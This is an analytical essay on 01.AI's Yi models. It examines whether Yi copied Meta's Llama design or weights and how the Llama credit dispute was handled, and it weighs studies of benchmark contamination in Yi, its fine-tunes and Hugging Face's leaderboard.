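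People who load Yi in Llama's format normally use transformers, Hugging Face's software library. A Hugging Face maintainer wrote that the library's Llama code is not subject to Meta's licence, that Hugging Face had made sure of this when it added support for Llama, and that renaming two tensors would not change it. The passage JosephusCheung had quoted supports this reply, because the definition in it covers only material "distributed by Meta" through its download page.

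That settles the argument about running Yi, but not entirely the one about how 01.AI built it. In *Yi*, the company acknowledges that its code "is based on LLaMA's implementation", but doesn't specify whether this means Meta's code or Hugging Face's version. If 01.AI used Meta's Llama 2 code, Meta might have had grounds to complain, but there is no sign that it did.

After the rename, the critic, JosephusCheung, opened a second thread, *Ownership of Yi model derivatives*, to ask who now owned modified versions of Yi, given that its settings file labelled it a Llama model. 01.AI answered that the label meant it had explicitly used Llama's architecture, but that Yi was still not a derivative of Llama. JosephusCheung closed the discussion, although 01.AI had not answered the question about ownership.

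### Weights, design and credit

Much of the confusion came from conflating whether 01.AI copied Llama's weights, whether it used Llama's design, and whether it gave credit.

There is no good evidence that 01.AI copied Llama's weights, and nobody in the thread produced any sign of it. Yi-34B's tensors have the wrong shape to be copies. The model has 60 layers and represents each token with 7,168 numbers, while the 70B Llama 2 has 80 layers and uses 8,192. Meta tested a 34B Llama 2 but never released it. Yi-6B is a closer match, with the same number of layers and the same width as the 7B Llama 2, but it has four key-value heads where Llama has 32, and its vocabulary is twice as large. A developer could convert one into the other and continue training, so the shapes alone don't rule out copying for the small model. Outsiders also can't repeat the training to check. The European Open Source AI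 Index, which rates how much developers disclose, lists the training data of Yi's base model as undocumented and describes only sparse examples of the code for initial training.

01.AI used Llama's design with three slight modifications, which its technical report lists. The first is grouped-query attention, which Meta had already used in its 70B model. The second reduces the width of a step inside each layer from 4 to 8/3 times the width of the model, a ratio Meta had described in its first Llama paper. The third raises the base frequency for long texts, which changes a single number. A participant who read the code in November likewise found no differences apart from the names.

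01.AI did not credit Llama at first. The original model card, which TheBloke's page preserves, describes the Yi models as "trained from scratch" and mentions Llama only as a competing model in the benchmark table and as the source of a testing method. The phrase is fair for the weights, since training did not start from an existing model, but readers could easily take it to cover the design as well. 01.AI later added a note thanking the Llama community for reducing the work of building a model.

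It is harder to judge whether the company meant to hide the connection. Its explanations were vague, and an experiment would not obviously require changing those two names. But the change would have hidden very little, since the rest of the tensors kept their Llama names and 01.AI had published the code for anyone to compare. Carelessness seems more likely to me than concealment, and it fits Lin's quick correction.

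### The New York Times and EleutherAI

The dispute came up again three months later in a New York Times article about China's reliance on American AI. *China's Rush to Dominate A.I. Comes With a Twist* (Mozur, Liu and Metz, 2024), published on 21 February, opened with Yi's leaderboard success. It then reported that some of the technology in 01.AI's system came from Llama, and that the company had "built on Meta's technology, training its system with new data".

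Lee said by email that his company had built on Llama "like most other A.I. companies" and that using open-source technology was standard practice. He said 01.AI had trained its model from scratch and that its own data and algorithms were the main reasons for the model's performance. Meta raised no objection to Yi in the article. It pointed to earlier remarks by its global affairs chief, Nick Clegg, that sharing its models openly helped spread the company's values and standards and thereby secure American leadership.

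EleutherAI published a rebuttal, which traced the error to a misreading of the Hugging Face thread. Its main argument was that Meta had not invented Llama's design. Google researchers introduced the activation function (a small calculation inside each layer) in 2020 and grouped-query attention in 2023. Zhuiyi Technology, a Chinese company, introduced rotary position embedding in 2021. Several groups, one of them partly Chinese, had proposed putting normalization before each step instead of after it. Published papers described all of these techniques, so 01.AI could have built the same model if Meta had never released Llama.

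Meta had not released its training data or the software it used for training, so 01.AI had to produce its own. EleutherAI considered the data and software the real difference between one language model and another. It did not blame the reporters, who it thought could not be expected to know the background.

EleutherAI is right about the most important point, that Yi is not a fine-tune of Meta's model. The first half of the Times account is accurate, as 01.AI's technical report confirmed two weeks later. But "training its system with new data" suggests that 01.AI took Meta's trained model and improved it. The article encourages that reading by quoting an investor, Jenny Xiao, who said that many Chinese firms use "fine-tuned versions of Western models".

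EleutherAI's history slightly understates Meta's contribution. Meta chose a combination of known parts and showed that it trained reliably at large scale, and its release led other developers to write tools that Yi then benefited from. The reporters' wider claim also had some basis, although Yi was a weak example of dependence on American weights. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford brief on Chinese open-weight models, notes that many Chinese labs initially built on Llama and its architecture.

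### What became of Yi

01.AI released Yi-1.5 on 13 May 2024, in sizes of 6, 9 and 34 billion parameters. The company had trained the earlier models on another 500 billion tokens to improve their weak mathematics and coding. It released a programming model, Yi-Coder, in September, and Yi-Lightning, which it offered only as an online service, in October.

01.AI then gave up large-scale pretraining. In January 2025, Lee denied that the company was negotiating to sell its pretraining team to Alibaba's cloud unit, but Huxiu's *李开复为零一万物讲新故事* (2026) reports that 01.AI handed most of its model-training and infrastructure staff to Alibaba early that year. Both accounts could be true if the staff moved without a sale. By March 2025, 01.AI was building business systems on models from DeepSeek, a Chinese rival. Bloomberg's *AI Pioneer Sees Handful of Models Surviving US, China Shakeout* (2025) reported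 Lee's forecast that three Chinese model makers would survive, and he named DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance but not 01.AI.

Lee later gave a financial reason in an interview with Song Sihang (2026), *对话李开复*. He said that base models had become a war of resources, and that 01.AI had asked itself how much money it would take to come first and how likely it was to succeed. Lee's new model for the company was Palantir, an American firm that sells data software to governments and large companies. 01.AI had about 500 million yuan of orders in 2025, of which Huxiu counts 250 million as audited revenue, and it plans to list in Hong Kong in 2027.

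Stanciuc (2026) reported in July, in *Kai-Fu Lee stopped building AI models and started selling enterprise data infrastructure*, that 01.AI fine-tunes other developers' open-weight models for business customers. This is roughly what the Times had wrongly implied about Yi. TechNode's *Kai-Fu Lee’s 01.AI secures Hangzhou state investment worth hundreds of millions* (2026) lists DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and GLM among those models. 01.AI's public platform stopped offering model trials and programming access in September 2026. The following month the company agreed to set up its headquarters in Hangzhou in return for investment from state-backed funds there.

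## Did the scores reflect ability or contamination?

A benchmark measures ability only if the model wasn't trained on its questions. A model that was may reproduce an answer it could not have worked out. Critics suspected this kind of contamination in 01.AI's base models, in fine-tunes of those models, and across Hugging Face's leaderboard as a whole, and the evidence is different for each.

### How test questions get into training data

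Much contamination is probably accidental. The students who compiled MMLU took its questions from practice exams and other free material on the web, and the test has since spread to many sites, so a web crawl picks up both the source material and copies of the test. Infini-gram mini's *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System*, which searches large text collections for benchmark questions, found between 9.0% and 13.5% of MMLU in six Common Crawl releases from 2025.

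Those crawls are too recent to have been in Yi's training data, which ends in June 2023. Two older collections are a better guide to how many of MMLU's questions may have been in it. The Pile, which EleutherAI published at the end of 2020, contains 13.2% of them, and DCLM-baseline, a filtered set of web pages from before 2023, contains 28.4%.

A match may or may not include the answer. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) gives examples of both kinds for Meta's Llama models. One MMLU question matched a page almost word for word, including the answer. Another matched a page that had neither the options nor the answer. A match without the answer helps a model less, but may still give it an advantage.

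Developers can also pick up benchmark data from other datasets they add, or train on it deliberately. *Don't Make Your LLM an Evaluation Benchmark Cheater* (2023) warns about leaks of test questions, the prompts used in testing, and related material such as a benchmark's own training questions. MMLU comes with an extra training set that includes questions from ARC, so training on it prepares a model for two of the leaderboard's tests. Training on practice questions is legitimate, but it makes comparisons unfair if only some developers do it and they don't disclose it.

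How much memorizing would it take to explain Yi-34B's lead? If a model has memorized a share *c* of the questions and answers the rest with accuracy *a*, its score is

*s* = *c* + (1 − *c*)*a*.

If Yi-34B was no better on MMLU than Falcon-180B, which scored 70.5%, it would have had to memorize about 20% of the questions, beyond any Falcon had memorized, to reach 76.35%. The web contained that many, but Falcon's developers also trained mainly on Common Crawl, and a model doesn't reliably memorize a page it has seen once. The ARC results are also evidence against memorization as the explanation. Yi-34B trailed both its rivals on ARC, even though DCLM-baseline contains 34.1% of the harder questions, the ones the leaderboard used.

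01.AI's data cleaning does not rule out contamination, since *Yi* mentions no removal of test questions. Deduplication compares training documents only with each other, so it leaves a leaked question in the data, though in fewer copies.

### Looking for traces in the models

In November 2023 the public argument about Yi was over Llama's design, and contamination seems hardly to have come up. By mid-December a Hugging Face user had written that there was "a good chance Yi is contaminated", along with many other models (TNTOutburst, in *Black Box Benchmarks over Contamination Scanning*). The post cited "recent conversations" but gave no evidence. It also called Yi-34B "a really good model" because people rated its chat version highly in blind comparisons.

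Outsiders can't search 01.AI's training data, so researchers have looked for signs of memorization in the models' behaviour. In April 2024, Xu, Wang and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models*, tested 31 models on the maths tests GSM8K and MATH. They used two measures:

- Perplexity, or how badly a model predicts a text, is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. They computed it on the solutions only.
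- For n-gram accuracy, they cut each problem and its solution off at five random points and checked whether the model continued with exactly the right next five tokens.

A strong model predicts any maths solution fairly well, so they had ChatGPT reword every problem three times and measured how far the scores worsened on the reworded versions. A model that has memorized the original wording should do noticeably worse. They then subtracted the percentage drop on the test problems from the drop on the training problems, which GSM8K's creators published for developers to use. These are their n-gram results for GSM8K:

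| Model | Drop on training problems (%) | Drop on test problems (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-14B | 50.49 | 15.33 | 35.16 |
| Aquila2-34B | 54.28 | 31.16 | 23.12 |
| Yi-34B | 24.60 | 13.05 | 11.55 |
| Yi-6B | 20.79 | 11.74 | 9.05 |
| Llama 2 7B | 6.03 | 2.21 | 3.82 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.21 | 5.25 | 0.96 |

Yi-34B had the tenth-largest difference, most likely because 01.AI's data included some of GSM8K's training problems, which would not be cheating. On MATH, Yi-34B's results were close to zero on both measures.

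The 13% drop on the test problems looks more suspicious, but it may be a side effect of training on other GSM8K problems. When Xu and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on 1,000 GSM8K problems, its drop on problems it had not seen rose from 2.7% to between 9% and 12%, presumably because it had learned the dataset's style. They also acknowledge that the method cannot distinguish a model that has seen both sets equally from one that has seen neither, since both get a difference near zero.

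Hugging Face added GSM8K to the leaderboard after Yi-34B reached first place, so GSM8K could not have put it there. *Training on the Benchmark Is Not All You Need* (Ni, Kong and colleagues, 2024) is more relevant because it included Yi-34B in a study of MMLU. The order of the options in a multiple-choice question is usually arbitrary, and the study's method relies on this. Four options can appear in 24 orders. If a model gives the published order a higher probability than any of the other 23, it may have seen the question before. By chance, this should happen for one question in 24, or about 4%.

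They also devised a version for cases where developers might have shuffled the options before training. It flags a question if any one order of the options is sufficiently more probable than the others. By this measure, Yi-34B ranked third of 35 models for MMLU leakage, behind two large Qwen models.

However, Ni and colleagues note that the models differed little on MMLU, and their own check shows that the ranking is unreliable. They trained a small Llama 2 on 500 MMLU questions and tested whether their method could tell these from 500 others. After one pass through the questions, the version of the method used for the ranking was right 51.4% of the time, which is close to chance. Their figures imply that it flagged 29% of the questions used in training and 27% of the others. It reached 80% accuracy only after ten passes.

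The simpler version did better, at 71% after one pass, but it still flagged about 20% of the untrained questions, far more than the 4% expected by chance. Some of them may already have been in Llama 2's training data. The order of the published answer options could also explain some of the flags, because it is often the natural one. Exam writers tend to list numbers from smallest to largest and to put "all of the above" last, and a good language model will assign that order a high probability even if the question wasn't in its training data. Such false positives would affect the strongest models most.

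There is less evidence of contamination in Yi-34B on the Chinese tests, where it had its largest leads. For CMMLU, the simpler version found about 4% leakage for essentially every model, and the five models with the most C-Eval leakage were all Qwen models. None of this work covered TruthfulQA, the test that put Yi-34B in first place.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a newer method that gives much clearer evidence. It lets a base model keep writing after it has answered a test question. Some models then reproduce other questions from the same test, with the answers, although none of these were in the prompt. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the HumanEval coding problems and 6.9% of MMLU, while DeepSeek's comparable model reproduced 9% of HumanEval and less than 0.1% of MMLU. An exact copy is hard to explain unless the model saw the question in training. The method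 misses reworded questions. The study covered four recent models but not Yi, though anyone could run the same test on Yi because its weights are public.

### New maths problems

A more direct approach is to write new questions and see whether scores fall. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They paid people to write 1,205 similar problems without help from language models, and kept the problems private. In 15 minutes, volunteers solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems or 4.4 new ones, so the new set is not harder.

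| Model | Old problems (%) | New problems (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | 8.0 |
| Yi-34B-Chat | 68.5 | 65.0 | 3.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 39.1 | 36.4 | 2.7 |
| Llama 2 70B | 55.2 | 54.4 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4 | 91.1 | 92.3 | −1.2 |

Yi-6B-Chat had the largest drop of the models listed, and the drop remained significant (5.8 points) with a different prompt. Its GSM8K score overstates its ability.

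For Yi-34B-Chat, the evidence is weak. Zhang and colleagues list a p-value of 0.03 and call their test two-tailed, but 0.03 is the one-tailed value for their z-score of 1.88. The two-tailed value is 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. With the other prompt, the drop shrank to 2.2 points and was not significant. Even on the new problems, Yi-34B-Chat scored ten points higher than Llama 2 70B, although the comparison favours Yi because the Llama model had no chat training.

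A drop also doesn't prove that a model was trained on the test questions. Across models, those that assigned higher probability to GSM8K's text tended to drop further, but the correlation was only 0.36. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may also have trained on similar problems, or picked whichever version of a model scored best. The only Yi models in the study were chat models, so any overfitting could have come from chat training instead of pretraining.

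### A fine-tune with an MMLU score of 85.6

One fine-tune faced much stronger accusations. CausalLM 34b-beta, from the group behind the earlier CausalLM 34B, scored 85.6 on MMLU, nine points above Yi-34B and close to GPT-4. If memorization alone explained the gain, the model would have memorized about 39% of the questions, according to the formula above.

In *How did you get the MMLU so high?*, the user distantquant asked how the model had scored so well. A developer credited large amounts of synthetic text, which the team had made by having language models process ordinary documents, but conceded that some unintentional contamination was "inevitable" for MMLU in particular. The developer also said that the score brought no tangible benefit and that the model fell far short of GPT-4.

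Another participant tried to calculate the fine-tune's "real" score from the results of a contamination checker, which had given the fine-tune 0.38 and Yi-34B 0.30. The participant treated the 0.08 difference as the share of the score that came from cheating and took 8% off 85.6 to get 78.8. The developer answered that the checker's output is a probability of contamination and isn't linearly related to the score. The same calculation would cut the MMLU score of Microsoft's Orca-2-7B from 56 to 25, which is what random guessing gives.

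The developer was right about the arithmetic, but that doesn't explain how a fine-tune gained nine points on a test of broad knowledge. In *Temp, Will Delete Soon*, a user called Phil337 considered such a gain impossible and openly accused the developers of cheating. The developers released only part of the training data, and the concession about contamination is stronger evidence than the checker. Contamination seems very likely, but nothing in the exchange shows that it was deliberate, and we can infer little from it about 01.AI's own model.

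Phil337 also criticized Yi itself, saying he thought its makers, like those of Phi and Qwen, had dropped most popular knowledge from their data to gain points on MMLU. When he asked about films and celebrities, the models made things up, in one case listing an 18th-century author in the cast of a 1990s movie. He gave no measurements. If he was right, Yi's MMLU score would be genuine but would overstate how much the model knows about subjects MMLU doesn't test.

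### Tests where memorized answers help less

Chatbot Arena has no fixed questions. Visitors put a question of their own to two unnamed models and vote for the better reply. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* update of December 2023, from the research group that runs the site, gave these ratings:

| Model | Rating | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 1217 | 7,007 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo-0613 | 1112 | 15,974 |
| Tulu-2-DPO-70B | 1105 | 2,922 |
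| Yi-34B-Chat | 1102 | 3,123 |
| Starling-LM-7B-alpha | 1083 | 2,250 |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 1069 | 8,659 |

The difference between two models' ratings predicts how often one should beat the other. A model that leads by *d* points has an expected share of wins of 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), with a tie counting as half a win. Yi-34B-Chat led Llama-2-70B-chat by 33 points, which gives it an expected share of about 55%. Its expected share against GPT-3.5 was 49%. With 3,123 votes, the margin of error on Yi's rating is very roughly 12 points either way, so its lead over Llama is probably real, but the gap to GPT-3.5 may not be.

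These results are good evidence that Yi-34B was a capable model, since a model can't memorize answers to questions that visitors make up on the spot. They don't confirm its MMLU lead, because ratings also depend on chat training, tone and formatting. Starling, with only 7 billion parameters, came within 20 points of Yi-34B-Chat.

*Yi* also reports results from AlpacaEval, which has GPT-4 compare a model's replies with those of an older OpenAI model. Yi-34B-Chat won 94.1% of these comparisons, Llama-2-70B-chat 92.7% and GPT-3.5 89.4%. This ranking is less convincing because it puts Llama ahead of GPT-3.5, while people's votes in the Arena put GPT-3.5 ahead by more than 40 points.

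Developers can game preference rankings too. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reported that a few large companies tested many private versions of their models in Chatbot Arena and published only the best results. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Picking the highest of many noisy ratings inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good. There is no sign that 01.AI did this in 2023.

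01.AI checked for overfitting with Hungary's 2023 high-school maths exam, which xAI's developers had already tried on Grok. If a model does well on GSM8K but badly on a fresh exam, its developers have probably trained it too narrowly. *Yi* reports that Yi-34B-Chat did well on both and Yi-6B-Chat did poorly on both. This is useful evidence against overfitting, but it comes from a single short exam. The exam was also held in May 2023, a month before Yi's training data ends, so the questions may not have been new to the model.

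Yi-34B ranks fifth in Epoch AI's index with 117 points, level with a Stability AI model from July 2023 and nine behind GPT-4. This ranking is not fully independent evidence of ability, because the results listed for Yi-34B include MMLU and GSM8K, and any contamination there would carry over into the index. The results also include 15% on GPQA Diamond, a four-option science test on which guessing should give 25%. A score that low suggests a problem with answer formatting rather than a lack of knowledge.

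### Hugging Face changes the tests

The evidence that scores overstated ability was stronger for the leaderboard as a whole than for Yi-34B. By December 2023, fine-tunes and merged models with only 7 or 10 billion parameters filled the top places. Zhang and colleagues later tested several little-known models from near the top on their new maths problems, and many did substantially worse than on GSM8K.

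The users in TNTOutburst's thread disagreed about how to handle contaminated models. TNTOutburst opposed flagging them, because a flag on Yi would also discredit the hundreds of models built from it, perhaps including the best ones. He or she proposed secret test questions instead. Another user objected that outsiders could not verify the resulting scores, and suggested a filter to show only models from companies and universities. Clefourrier, the Hugging Face employee who had announced the autumn's new tests, ruled out secret tests for this leaderboard but liked the idea of a filter.

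In June 2024 Hugging Face replaced all six tests. It said that models had reached human level on several of them, that MMLU contained errors, and that some developers had fine-tuned models on GSM8K and TruthfulQA questions. The new set included MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question instead of four; GPQA, whose creators restrict downloads to keep it out of training data; and MuSR, whose long puzzles come from a program that can generate new ones. The other three were the hardest MATH problems, BBH, and IFEval, which checks whether a model follows exact instructions.

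Hugging Face also rescaled the scores so that random guessing scores zero. On that scale, Yi-34B's 76.35 on MMLU would become (76.35 − 25) / 75, or 68.5%.

Yi's successor, Yi-1.5-34B-Chat, held up well, ranking fourth in the first results behind models from Alibaba, Meta and Microsoft. This is only indirect evidence about Yi-34B, since the newer model had extra training. Hugging Face also found that the old GSM8K test had given zero to some models that could do maths, most of them from 01.AI, because the program stopped reading an answer at the first colon.
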